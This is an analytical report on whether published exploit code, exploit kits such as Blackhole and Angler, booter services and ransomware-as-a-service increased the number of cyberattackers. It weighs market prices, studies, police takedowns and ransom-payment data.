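Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) covered almost 60,000 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020. Attackers had exploited 3.7% of them, and about a third of those had public exploit code. The flaws with code attracted nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without it, and six times as many organisations detected attacks on them. For flaws that let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely, the difference in activity was nearly 30-fold. Kenna also found that attacks happened 98 days earlier on average when code came out before the patch than when the patch came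 first. Volume 6 had found a difference of 47 days, but over a shorter period, and the gap widens the longer the flaws are tracked.

It isn't clear how much of this the code caused. People write exploits for flaws that are easy to use and found in popular software, and attackers favour those flaws for the same reasons. The analysts write in Volume 6 that the burst of exploit code around a patch's release probably means that many people have realised at once that the flaw is important. Code may also come out before a patch because researchers have caught attackers already using the flaw, in which case the early attacks led to the early code.

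Volume 7 says it ruled out all other explanations for the 98 days, but it tested only two: that early code leads to earlier patching, and that it leads to earlier detection. It did not compare flaws that were equally attractive to attackers. A better test would follow the same flaw before and after somebody publishes code for it. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1*, which drew on Metasploit among other collections of exploits, comes closer to this and reports that detections rose five-fold once code was out. That rise could still include attacks that security firms learned to recognise from the code.

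Even if publishing code does cause many more attacks on a flaw, existing attackers may only have switched to it from other flaws. None of these studies counted attackers, and the 15-fold difference is a comparison between flaws, so it can show which flaws attackers chose but not whether there were more attackers.

Volume 7 found that less than 0.2% of all recorded activity happened on the day that security firms deployed a signature for the flaw, and it described exploitation as "more of a slow burn than an explosion". If new exploits had regularly brought in thousands of novices at once, the activity would probably have been much more concentrated in time. The figures are still consistent with novices arriving steadily in small numbers.

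### The dispute over publishing attack tools

Metasploit's supporters say that a company can't know whether its defences work until somebody attacks them, and that criminals shouldn't be the first to try. A free tool lets organisations with small budgets run tests that used to require expensive software. A working exploit also proves to a sceptical manager or software maker that a flaw is real, and helps security firms write detection signatures. Some go further and argue that publishing details of a flaw before a patch exists is the only way to make slow companies act.

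The critics reply that attackers download the same tools. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier did not call for secrecy, but they wanted people who publish Metasploit exploits to know that their work was helping "well organized entities" with bad intentions. In 2020 the security researcher Paul Litvak mapped open-source attack tools to the criminal and state groups that had used them. This kind of mapping is good evidence that free tools help capable attackers but poor evidence about novices, because analysts track groups important enough to have a name, so their records leave out a teenager who tries a tool for an afternoon.

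Kenna sided with the critics, based on Volume 7. In a press release carried by OurCrowd (2021), it called the research a definitive answer to one of the longest-running debates in cybersecurity. In *How a Private Dust-Up Over Publicizing Exploits Became Very Public*, the company put the share of attack activity aimed at flaws with public code at about 85%. The 15-fold difference would imply a somewhat higher share, roughly 90% or more.

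Volume 7 is more convincing about whether early exploit code helps defenders than about how much it helps attackers. If early code prompted organisations to fix their systems, they should have patched those flaws faster. Instead, they took 63 days on average when the code came before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. Signatures also took longer to appear when the code came first. These comparisons have the same weakness as the others, since the two sets of flaws may differ in other ways, but they don't support the idea that early code helps defenders.

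Ransbotham and Mitra's results suggest the opposite, because if attackers gave up sooner on publicly announced flaws, defenders had probably put some protection in place. Both findings may be right, since a company can block an attack with a temporary measure, such as switching off the affected feature, and still take two months to install the patch. Ransbotham and Mitra also studied announcements, which tell defenders what to protect but save attackers much less effort than a working exploit does.

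Much of the evidence is about when to publish exploit code, though people on both sides often argue as if the only choice were whether to publish it. In Volume 6, about a quarter of the exploit code came out before the patch. A rule against publishing before the patch would not affect the other three-quarters, and it would hinder security testers little, since they could have the code a few weeks later. Kenna's analysts praised Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, for giving organisations an extra 30 days to install patches before it published full details. In a study for the security company F5, the Cyentia Institute also supported waiting for a patch before disclosing a flaw.

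A delay between a patch and the exploit's arrival in Metasploit helps organisations that patch in that time. Volume 6 estimates that organisations needed about a month to fix half of their vulnerable machines and about five months to fix 80%. An exploit that reaches Metasploit a month after the patch therefore still works against many machines, and a novice who doesn't need the newest flaw can attack machines that their owners never patch.

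The strongest argument for publishing exploit code is that attackers would get it anyway. This holds up fairly well for skilled attackers, since about two-thirds of the exploited flaws in Volume 7 were exploited without any known public code, though some flaws need no special code at all. It holds up much less well for people who can't write an exploit and don't know anyone who would give them one. The harm that depends on publication is therefore mostly done by novices, the group that research has measured least.

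## What did exploit kits change?

Exploit kits let criminals rent browser attacks. Unlike Metasploit, a kit chose the exploit automatically and tried it on everyone who opened a particular web page. The most successful kit, Blackhole, probably caused a large and fairly quick rise in attacks during 2011. It is harder to tell whether kits also brought in new attackers, because researchers have counted web pages, sellers and kits, but not customers.

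### How a kit split the work

An attack through a kit needed visitors, exploits and a payload, and three different people could supply them. *Evolution of Exploit Kits* (Chen and Li, 2015) describes how this worked. Traffic sellers collected visitors through hacked websites, malicious advertisements and spam, and buyers could request visitors from a single country. The kit's author provided the exploits. When a visitor arrived, the kit checked their browser and add-ons and tried a matching exploit. If it worked, the visitor's computer downloaded and ran a payload that the kit's customer had chosen. The customer tracked the results on a control panel, which already showed victims' locations in the MPack kit of 2006.

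Some services took over more of the work. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes businesses that sold infected computers by the batch. The customer supplied a payload and paid, and the service found the visitors and ran the kit. One such service bought visitors from website owners for $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand and sent those visitors to Blackhole. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel suggested that it infected 9% to 14% of the computers it attacked. On those figures, the service spent less than four cents on traffic for each infected computer.

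### What a kit cost, and what customers had to know

Researchers have collected some of the prices that sellers advertised on criminal forums. The table draws on Chen and Li, Grier and colleagues, Burgess's *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022), and Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016). Trend Micro, a security company, also published Chen and Li's paper.

| Kit | When | Price | Source |
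|---|---|---|---|
| WebAttacker | 2006 | $20, including technical support | Chen and Li |
| MPack | December 2006 | $1,000 | Chen and Li |
| Phoenix | November 2009 | $400 for use on one web domain | Grier and colleagues |
| Phoenix | By 2012 | From $2,200 | Grier and colleagues |
| Blackhole, licence | 2011 | $700 for three months, $1,500 for a year | Burgess |
| Blackhole, ready-made server | 2012 | From $50 for an hour to $500 for a month | Grier and colleagues |
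| Neutrino | 2016 | $3,500 a month, then $7,000 | Trend Micro |

Grier and colleagues couldn't explain why a month of Blackhole cost only ten times as much as an hour, so one of the two figures may be wrong. Still, for most of this period a few hundred dollars was enough to get started.

The rent was probably not the main obstacle. Customers also needed visitors, a payload that security software wouldn't recognise and a way to make money from infected machines. They could buy help with all of these, so they needed less technical skill than an exploit writer, but they had to know whom to buy from and how to avoid being cheated. Allodi needed about six months to get into the Russian market he studied. He had to build a reputation on related hacking forums, partly in Russian, before the administrators let him in. They had introduced these checks after Russian police arrested a prominent member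 in 2013, and later relaxed them.

In the threshold model, an exploit kit removed the need to understand exploits, but customers still needed criminal contacts. Kits therefore mostly gave new capabilities to people who had the contacts but not the technical skill, such as spammers and fraudsters, many of whom were already criminals. Trend Micro, which sells security products, exaggerated when it wrote that services like these meant anyone could become a cybercriminal with minimal investment.

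Not every customer got the best exploits. Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reported that Blackhole's author was buying exploits for a second kit, which cost more than Blackhole and had far fewer customers.

### What Grier and colleagues found

Grier and colleagues studied how much of the malicious software in circulation came through kits. Their main source was Google's Safe Browsing system, which opened suspicious pages in a real browser and recorded any attack. It supplied 77,353 addresses of malicious pages on 16,302 domains. They also used a public list of pages that led to the Blackhole and Phoenix kits. In the spring of 2012 they collected 10,308 different malicious programs from the two sources, ran them in a sealed environment and sorted them into families by behaviour.

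Just over 47% of the domains in Google's data led to a kit. Blackhole accounted for 28% and its nearest rival, Incognito, for 10%. Another 49% led straight to a malicious program, and the team couldn't tell whether a kit had been involved, so the kits' true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The paper's summary attributes 92% of the malicious addresses to nine kits, but that figure appears to include the pages that nobody could link to a kit.

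The programs belonged to at least 32 families. Many stole passwords or posed as antivirus software and demanded payment, while others installed further programs for paying clients. ZeroAccess, one of these installers, received 35% of the estimated visits. By comparison, the malicious email attachments that the team collected were mostly worms that were almost nine years old and that nobody controlled any more. Kits had become one of the main ways to spread current malicious software.

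None of this measures the number of attackers. Criminals could buy SpyEye, a program for stealing bank passwords, much as they could rent a kit, so a single malware family might have had many operators, some of whom could also have spread other families. Counting domains doesn't give the number of attackers either, because half of the domains that hosted the attacks lasted no more than 2.5 hours before their operators had to move to another.

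### What Allodi found

Allodi followed the Russian market for seven years and recorded 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities. Twenty-two sellers offered these exploits in 38 packages, only six of which were exploit kits. Another six were malicious programs with exploits built in, and the other 26 were exploits sold on their own.

Allodi describes the market as expanding, with more sellers, more exploits and generally rising prices. But the growth in packages came mainly from exploits sold on their own, while the number of kit releases and updates stayed about the same from year to year. Prices rose for malicious programs with exploits, but kit prices fell by roughly a quarter a year. Prices for exploits sold on their own rose so little that the increase could be due to chance. The fall in kit prices is based on about five kits, and Neutrino, at $7,000 a month, was an exception.

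An exploit cost much less inside a kit. Dividing each package's price equally among its exploits gives an average of about $100 in a kit and $2,000 for an exploit sold on its own. These figures aren't quite comparable, because Allodi priced a kit at three weeks' rent and the other exploits at their purchase price. A customer who rented a kit for a year would have paid nearly $1,800 per exploit, though the rent also covered updates and other services. The saving was therefore much smaller for long-term users, but a kit reduced the cost of a beginner's first attempt from thousands of dollars to hundreds.

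Allodi suggests that lower prices may attract would-be criminals and so increase the number of attacks. His data offer some support for a link between lower prices and more attacks. Among otherwise similar packages, exploits in one that cost twice as much had about half the odds of appearing in attacks that Symantec detected. This could mean that cheaper exploits had more users or that the same users attacked more often. Allodi counted sellers but not their customers, so we can't tell which from his data.

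### The boom in kits

Trend Micro's *Exploit Kit*, a reference page, lists by name the kits that the company saw in use each year. Counting the names gives these totals:

| Year | Active kits | New kits |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2 | 2 |
| 2007 | 6 | 5 |
| 2008 | 7 | 3 |
| 2009 | 14 | 12 |
| 2010 | 11 | 6 |
| 2011 | 13 | 5 |
| 2012 | 26 | 20 |
| 2013 | 28 | 14 |
| 2014 | 16 | 3 |
| 2015 | 10 | 2 |
| 2016 (to June) | 7 | 0 |

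The number of active kits grew unevenly until 2011, doubled in 2012 and had fallen by three-quarters by mid-2016. Seventy new kits appeared from 2006 to 2014, but most had already disappeared by 2015, when Chen and Li wrote that there were 70 "in the wild". Their wording makes the market sound much larger than it was.

The number of products doubled in 2012, the only rise in the table that looks like a jump. Chen and Li think the success of the early kits encouraged people to make more, so many of the new kits were probably competing for existing customers. Allodi's count of new sellers stayed steady. His sample was small and came from one forum, so it doesn't contradict Trend Micro's list, but it is a reason not to assume that the whole trade doubled.

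### How big was Blackhole?

Blackhole appeared in 2010 and soon dominated the market. Writers often repeat the claim that it was behind 95% of all malicious web addresses in late 2011. Burgess attributes this figure to "security researchers", but it came from a single company, M86 Security, and described only the addresses that M86's own systems had identified, according to a news story reproduced by Vulners, a vulnerability database. In its press release about its report, M86 called Blackhole the most successful kit of late 2011 but didn't mention the 95% figure.

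Other counts gave very different results. The antivirus company AVG published its figures in *The Blackhole Toolkit Commercializing Cybercrime* (2012) and in a later press release, *Blackhole Exploit Toolkit 2.0 and Mobile Banking Malware are top Trends* (2012). SecurityWeek's *Sophos Blackhole Will Get More Complex* reports a much lower estimate from the security company Sophos.

| Who counted | Period | Blackhole's share |
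|---|---|---|
| M86 Security | July to December 2011 | 95% of malicious web addresses |
| AVG | 2011 | 70% of attacks |
| AVG | April to June 2012 | 75% of attack toolkits, 51% of all malware |
| AVG | July to September 2012 | Almost 76% of attack toolkits, 63% of all malware |
| Grier and colleagues | Spring 2012 | 28% of domains that led to an attack |
| Sophos | 2012 | 27% of exploit sites and redirects |

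Much of the disagreement about Blackhole's share comes from using different totals. In the data that Grier and colleagues used, its share rises from 28% to 57% if one excludes the pages they couldn't link to any kit. A company whose products were good at recognising Blackhole would also have found more of it. Blackhole was the leading kit in every count, but the counts only narrow its share of web attacks to somewhere between a quarter and nearly all.

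A large share could also mean only that customers had switched from other kits. The best evidence against this comes from Microsoft, which reported that detections of attacks through web pages "increased steeply in the second half of 2011", mainly because of Blackhole. A SecurityWeek columnist saw no obvious drop in other types of exploit in Microsoft's next report, and concluded that Blackhole's attacks had added to the existing ones. New detection rules may account for part of the rise. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that attack volume jumped about a year after the kit went on sale.

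### After the arrest of Blackhole's author

In October 2013, Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, known as Paunch. The kit's services shut down, but experts interviewed for *Blackhole Exploit Services Shut Down After Reported Arrest of Creators* (Lemos, 2013) expected little lasting effect on the criminal underground.

Blackhole faded quickly after the arrest. SecurityWeek's *Blackhole Exploit Kit Use Falls Off After Arrest* reported that the number of spam campaigns using it dropped and hadn't recovered two weeks later, and that some groups had begun to change tactics. Microsoft reported far fewer attacks on Adobe Reader in the second half of 2013, partly because Blackhole had become less common. But attacks through web pages were already declining for other reasons. In the first half of the year, Blackhole's author had removed a popular Java exploit from the kit, which helped reduce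 attacks on that flaw. *SIRv16*, a Microsoft post about the same report, linked only some of the year's decline to the arrest.

Trend Micro's list offers another way to judge the effect. Of the 28 kits active in 2013, 15 were missing in 2014. That was close to the usual rate, since about half of all kits disappeared in most years, including 7 of the 13 active in 2011 and about 12 of the 26 active in 2012. The big change was in the number of new kits, which fell from 14 in 2013 to 3 in 2014. The arrest may have frightened off newcomers, as Chen and Li suggest, although the business was also becoming harder.

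Blackhole's customers had plenty of alternatives. By 2014 SweetOrange, a kit from 2012, accounted for more than a third of the kit attacks Trend Micro saw. Angler, which appeared in 2013, accounted for 60% of kit activity in 2015. At the end of that year kits were by far the most common type of exploit Microsoft's security software encountered, although there were barely a third as many active kits as in 2013. So the experts were right that the arrest wouldn't end the trade. These figures don't show how many of Blackhole's customers moved to a rival and how many gave up.

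### The disappearance of Angler

Angler vanished in June 2016, after Russian authorities broke up a criminal ring. Trend Micro said that police had arrested 50 people accused of using the kit to spread malicious software and that the group had made $25 million.

The decline had begun well before the arrests. Microsoft published the share of computers running its security software that encountered each kit in a given quarter:

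| Kit | July–Sept 2015 | Oct–Dec 2015 | Jan–March 2016 | April–June 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angler | 0.71% | 0.92% | 0.53% | 0.40% |
| RIG | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| Neutrino | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

Angler's rate fell by 42% in the first quarter of 2016, when the ring was still at large. RIG and Neutrino declined as well, so customers can't simply have been moving from one kit to another. In the next quarter, Angler fell by another 0.13 percentage points while its two rivals gained 0.08 between them, or about 60% of Angler's loss. This doesn't establish that 60% of the lost traffic moved to the rivals, because Angler was still running for most of that quarter and much of their gain may have come before it disappeared.

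Neutrino's price is better evidence that customers moved. Its operators doubled the rent to $7,000 a month when Angler faltered, which would have made little sense unless they expected Angler's customers to come to them. Microsoft thought encounters with RIG and Neutrino might rise significantly in the second half of the year, but that forecast doesn't show how much of Angler's traffic the two kits eventually took over.

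### How software updates weakened the kits

Exploit kits depended on the millions of people who browsed with outdated software, so kit writers didn't need to find new flaws. The security company Solutionary reviewed 26 common kits at the end of 2012 and found that 58% of the flaws they targeted were more than two years old, according to Help Net Security's *Most exploit kits originated in Russia, say researchers*. In the Russian market, half of the exploits making their first appearance in a kit targeted flaws that had already been public for at least 294 days.

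Software companies gradually removed this advantage. The number of flaws that attackers used to run programs remotely fell from 70 in 2010 to 20 in 2013, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Security Report Shows Most Malware Infects by Deception*. Kit authors once targeted Microsoft software, Adobe software and Java about equally, but by 2013 they targeted Java in more than 70% of cases.

This made the kits vulnerable to changes in how browsers handled Java. Browsers began asking users for permission before running add-ons, and Softpedia's *Users should update all browser components with no delay* (2014) said this was why Java had dropped off Trend Micro's list of the kits' main targets. From January 2014, Java by default blocked web programs that had no digital signature. Later that year, Microsoft updated Internet Explorer to block old versions of Java. By 2016, encounters with Java exploits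 were negligible, but kit authors had already turned to Adobe's Flash Player, a browser add-on for video and games.

Flash then became harder to attack too. In the first half of 2016, Microsoft noted that researchers had found fewer previously unknown Flash exploits in use than in comparable periods of 2015, and that kit authors had added fewer exploits for flaws Adobe had already patched. It partly credited Adobe's new protections. Adobe supported Flash until the end of 2020, so Flash's retirement can't have started the kits' decline, though it did remove a target they had relied on.

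Updates probably did more lasting damage to the exploit kit trade than arrests. When police removed a leading kit, its customers could rent another, but a browser update made the same exploits useless in every kit at once. The kits that survived needed newer exploits, which cost more to find or buy. This may be why so few people launched new kits after 2013, and why Neutrino could charge so much in 2016. The two effects are hard to separate because the most important changes to Java and Internet Explorer came within about a year of Paunch's arrest.

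### New attackers or busier ones?

The data show a near-jump in attack volume in late 2011, followed by a decline over several years with a few sharp drops. The number of kits also jumped in 2012. There is no data series for the attacker population, and the nearest substitute, Allodi's count of sellers, rose in a straight line.

Attacks could increase sharply without many new attackers, because a kit's reach depended on how many visitors its customer could send to it. Half of the hacked domains that Grier and colleagues studied received no more than about 30 lookups a day in their data, but the busiest 1% each received more than 22,000. One criminal with access to a popular website could therefore have caused more attacks than hundreds of beginners with obscure ones. In 2011, somebody used the hacked website of MySQL, a widely used database program, to send visitors to Blackhole.

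The malicious programs also suggest that many customers were established criminals. Of the 17 families that received the most visits, nine, accounting for about 70% of the visits, also turned up in the team's collections from other sources, such as email attachments and pirated software. Their operators seem to have added kits to the ways they were already spreading these programs. This is only suggestive, since different people may have been using the same program. Incognito, the second most popular kit, delivered SpyEye from 92% of its domains, which would be odd if it had a large and varied group of customers.

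Blackhole is the kit most likely to have brought in new people. It was cheap to rent, came with support and delivered nine of the 17 leading malware families, more than any other kit, so it must have had a fair number of customers. Some of them had probably never been able to attack browsers before. But a spammer who starts to infect computers does not add to the total number of cybercriminals.

Kits probably did more to make existing criminals productive than to create new ones. They let each customer attack far more people, with a better chance of success, than most could have alone. None of these studies had access to Blackhole's customer records, which might have settled the question by showing how many people rented the kit, how long they stayed and whether a few of them carried out most of the attacks.

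## Did attacks for hire bring in new attackers?

Booters almost certainly brought in new attackers, many of them teenagers with no technical skill. Unlike Blackhole's, several booters' customer databases have leaked, so there is direct evidence of how many people signed up. The effect of ransomware-as-a-service is harder to judge because nobody has counted how many of its affiliates were new to crime, though it did make break-ins far more profitable and let experienced criminals divide up the work.

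### What a booter's customer buys

A booter looks like an ordinary subscription website. The customer opens an account, chooses a package, pays and names a target, and the operator's machines carry out the attack. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reports that a month of attacks typically cost $10 to $20. In the most common kind of attack, the booter sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the return address, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim.

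These attacks are too weak to take down a major website, but they can disconnect a home user or an unprotected server for several minutes, which is usually all the customer wants. Home users made up 89% of American victims and 98% of British ones, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues. Professional Security, a trade magazine, describes gamers who use booters to retaliate against other players, and Vu and colleagues mention teenagers who disrupted online exams. Attacks increase during school holidays. Police mostly prosecute operators and warn customers, because they think most customers are minors.

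Few booter customers take even simple steps to hide who they are. When Vu and colleagues logged visits to booters that police had seized, only about 2% of sessions came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. By contrast, more than 60% of transactions in one market for laundering cryptocurrency came through such services. Many booter customers also believed what they were doing was legal.

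In the threshold model, a booter lowers the skill requirement almost to zero. Anyone who can shop online can launch an attack, so the number of new attackers depends mainly on how many people want to knock someone offline and have ten dollars to spend.

### How many people signed up

Police arrested the alleged operators of vDOS, a booter, in Israel in 2016. Its database listed tens of thousands of users and more than 150,000 attacks. Kelly's *DDoS Marketplace Shut Down After Europol Operation* reports that Webstresser had over 136,000 registered users when police closed it in 2018. Partial logs from Webstresser record about 412,000 attacks in just over four months, or roughly three for each registered user.

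Registered accounts outnumber attackers, because some people sign up and never attack, and others open several accounts. Even if Webstresser had only one attacker for every ten accounts, that would be nearly 14,000 people, about five times the number who defaced websites in the first half of 2022. In April 2026, European police emailed 75,000 people asking them to stop using such services, according to a headline listed by the security company Aviatrix.

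Most of these people probably couldn't have carried out the attacks themselves, because they would have needed a network of hijacked machines or a supply of servers to bounce traffic off. Some went on to learn more. Vu and colleagues note that many booter operators started out as customers of these services, which required no skill to use.

It is less clear how quickly the customers arrived, because the honeypot records that Collier and colleagues used begin in 2014, about four years after booters started selling to the general public, and so miss any initial rush. Attacks on the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland were flat until the beginning of 2017 and then grew steadily for two years, without a sudden jump. In the statistical model, attacks worldwide grew by about 1% a week, or roughly two-thirds a year.

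Some of the growth may come from how the honeypots work. Most of it was in attacks that use a directory protocol called LDAP, which the honeypots recorded unusually well because few real servers were available for them. The honeypots had picked up 98% of Webstresser's LDAP attacks but only a third of its attacks overall. If booters switched to LDAP from methods the honeypots often missed, the count would have risen without any more attacks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the totals booters published about themselves were also rising.

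### What happened when police stepped in

Collier and colleagues studied whether police action reduced attacks. They combined the honeypot records with weekly totals from about 150 booters, which advertise how many attacks they have carried out. They checked these totals for signs that they were made up, such as numbers that were always multiples of 1,000, and left out one booter whose totals failed the check.

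Their model adds seasonal terms to the interrupted time series described earlier and covers June 2016 to April 2019. They found five periods when attacks dropped well below the level the model predicted, and each matched an event in the news.

| Event | Date | Fall below expected level | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
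| British court sentences a teenager over vDOS | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences an author of Mirai | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers found the falls first and then looked for causes, so the matches are weaker evidence than if they had started with a list of events. There were many arrests and court cases in those three years, so a fall at almost any time would have been close to one. The last two falls also merged, with attacks staying below the expected level from late October 2018 until the end of February 2019, so it is hard to say how much of the second fall would have happened without the FBI.

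Differences between countries make a causal link more plausible. After police closed Webstresser, attacks on the United States and several European countries fell, while the change in Russia was too small to distinguish from chance. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled for four weeks, presumably in revenge.

Closing the forum section had the longest effect, although it took no booters offline. It made booters harder to find and removed a place where customers compared them. The FBI's operation took down seven working booters, including two of the three largest. The third ended up with about 60% of the market. The totals that booters reported started growing again in March, when one of the closed services returned under a similar name.

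*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same operation using five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It too found only a temporary reduction, and one booter was soon running again at a new address. Collier and colleagues say this study found a smaller fall than theirs, possibly because it didn't adjust for seasonal changes.

### Advertisements that kept newcomers away

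The best evidence that new customers caused the growth comes from an advertising campaign. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google ads that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters and warned them that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Attacks on British targets grew throughout 2017. They almost stopped growing during the campaign, while growth in attacks on American targets sped up by more than a quarter. Attacks on British targets began rising again in August. People who already have a booter account have little reason to search for one, so Collier and colleagues concluded that the warnings had mostly deterred newcomers. If so, the earlier growth in Britain came from new customers rather than from existing ones attacking more often.

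This evidence calls for some caution. The vDOS sentencing of a British teenager came just before the campaign, and police closed Webstresser during it. Either could have discouraged British customers in particular, though such effects usually lasted a few weeks, judging by the model. The study also uses the victim's country as a stand-in for the attacker's, which is reasonable for gamers who attack each other but imprecise. Similar advertisements in other European countries had mixed results.

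### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when they seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of the booters then operating. In May 2023 they seized another 13 domains. Vu and colleagues measured the effect with two honeypot networks, alerts from the security company Netscout and the booters' own attack totals, each covering two years.

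The first wave of seizures coincided with a clear fall in all four. The table's last column gives the coefficients from the study's models as percentages.

| Data | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Modelled fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, types of attack common among booters | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
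| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

The booters' totals are more than a thousand times the Hopscotch count, so they are better evidence of the trend than of the number of attacks. The raw falls are mostly larger than the modelled ones, partly because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. At Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, the models show a fall of 37% in the Hopscotch data and 18% in Netscout's, about the same as the falls a year later. The other two sources show no significant change that Christmas. Vu and colleagues think the seizures had a real effect because all four sources agree for Christmas 2022, but they accept that the figures may overstate it.

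The effect lasted about six weeks, though its true size is uncertain. The second wave had no significant effect in any of the four sources. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave came back, typically in about two days.

The booters' customers were slower to return. The websites that replaced those seized in the first wave attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, yet the number of attacks recovered completely. Many customers may have moved to new booters, since the recovery came mainly from small services setting up. But Vu and colleagues thought that the customers who followed the booters to their new addresses were a smaller and more committed group, so casual customers may instead have given up while the rest attacked more. In that case, the number of attackers stayed lower even after the number of attacks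 recovered.

### Easy to join, easy to leave

A booter's customer can start within minutes and has almost nothing to lose by stopping. They haven't learned a skill, built a reputation or bought equipment, and when the website closes they can't attack until they find another. A fairly small obstacle can therefore deter them. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues. Some of the others may have found a booter that still took ordinary payments, but many probably lost interest.

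Three-quarters of the internet addresses that visited the seized websites went to only one of them, which suggests that most customers didn't know where else to go. The other quarter visited several, so they could switch to another more easily. There were also fewer suppliers than seized websites, because many booters were shopfronts that passed orders to a larger one. After the seizures, ten booters handled 97% of the orders passed on in this way.

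These results fit a population with high turnover. Individual customers lose interest or grow out of it, but other teenagers with grudges replace them, so attacks recover once someone reopens a booter service. Booters created attackers by selling attacks to people who otherwise had no means of attacking. But each of these customers could do little harm, and most could attack only while the operator kept the service running.

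### Who does what in ransomware-as-a-service

Customers of ransomware-as-a-service, known as affiliates, have to do much more, because they must break into the victim's network themselves or buy access from a specialist called an access broker. The developers write the software that encrypts the victim's files, and they often also run a website for negotiating and collecting payment.

The affiliate usually keeps most of the ransom. Qilin, one of the largest services, pays affiliates up to 85%, according to Electronics Media's *India Among Top 10 Ransomware-Hit Nations in Q3 2025*. A booter's operator, by contrast, does all the work and keeps all the money. Ransomware developers accept as little as 15%, which suggests that good software is easier to find than people who can break into a company and make it pay.

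How much skill affiliates need is disputed. Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis write in *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022) that the arrangement gave less skilled criminals access to techniques that only experts had used before. They point to a leaked manual from Conti, a large Russian-speaking group, which explained to beginners how to take over a company's network. But the manual also shows how much beginners had to learn. Affiliates have to reach the important machines without setting off an alarm, and some read the victim's financial documents to decide how much to demand.

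Other affiliates rely on deception. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (October 2026) warned senior partners at law firms that several groups were studying their online profiles to trick them by email and telephone. Coveware, which handles ransom negotiations for victims, admitted using fear to get attention. Still, this kind of attack takes little technical skill but a good deal of nerve, research and fluent conversation, which a typical booter customer is unlikely to manage.

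Joining is fairly cheap. In 2025, LockBit, once the largest of these services, asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500. That might keep out a curious teenager, but it is trivial for someone who expects a share of a six-figure ransom.

### Following the ransoms

Oosthoek and colleagues built Ransomwhere, a public database of ransom payments. Criminals usually demand payment in Bitcoin, whose transactions are public, so anyone who knows the address a victim paid can see how much it received. The team took most of its addresses from earlier research and added 198 that members of the public reported in the second half of 2021, with evidence such as a screenshot of the ransom demand. The resulting data covered 13,497 payments worth $101.3 million.

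The study divides these payments between ransomware-as-a-service and what it calls commodity ransomware. The same technically capable person usually wrote and spread commodity ransomware, so despite its name it is not a commodity hacking tool as this report uses the term.

| | Commodity ransomware | Ransomware-as-a-service |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 71 | 16 |
| Payments | 4,799 | 8,698 |
| Total | $5.5 million | $95.7 million |
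| Average payment | About $1,100 | About $11,000 |

The averages, calculated from the other figures, understate the difference between the two. Nearly all of the service addresses belonged to Locky, an early service that demanded small sums from many people in 2016 and 2017. The other 15 services collected about $88 million through 123 addresses. Because most of these services used a new address for each victim, a typical ransom must have been in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

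A few cases account for much of the total. One service, NetWalker, received $26.7 million, and the researchers warn that their data on it were unusually complete. The meat company JBS made a single payment of $11 million in June 2021, which was most of what the services in the database earned that month. Victims also choose whether to report a payment. The database is therefore good evidence that the new services collected much larger ransoms, but poor evidence of their share of all ransomware.

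It is also very weak evidence about the number of attackers. There were 16 services, compared with 71 older operations, but each service could have had dozens of affiliates, so the number of people involved may have risen as the number of operations fell. We can't tell from the payments, because an affiliate's share passes through the same address as everyone else's.

### Payments since 2015

Ransomware victims paid more than $25 million in the two years to mid-2017, according to NYU's *Ransomware victims have paid out more than $25 million, Google study finds* (2017). In 2024 they paid $892 million, about 70 times as much per year. Researchers have become better at finding payments, so the true increase was probably smaller, but it was still very large.

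The recent figures come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives the totals and the latest share of victims who paid. The earlier shares come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and the typical payments come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

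| Year | Total payments | Victims who paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Not given | 78.9% | Not given |
| 2023 | Not given | 72.2% | Not given |
| 2024 | $892 million | 63.8% | $12,738 |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | 28% | $59,556 |

*Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks* (Bashir, 2026) reports that payments fell in both 2024 and 2025, but the second fall may not be real. Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million, then raised it as it identified more payments. It expects to raise its 2025 estimate to about $900 million for the same reason. The reported 8% decline compares the early estimate for 2025 with the revised one for 2024. Between the early estimates for the two years, payments rose by about 1%.

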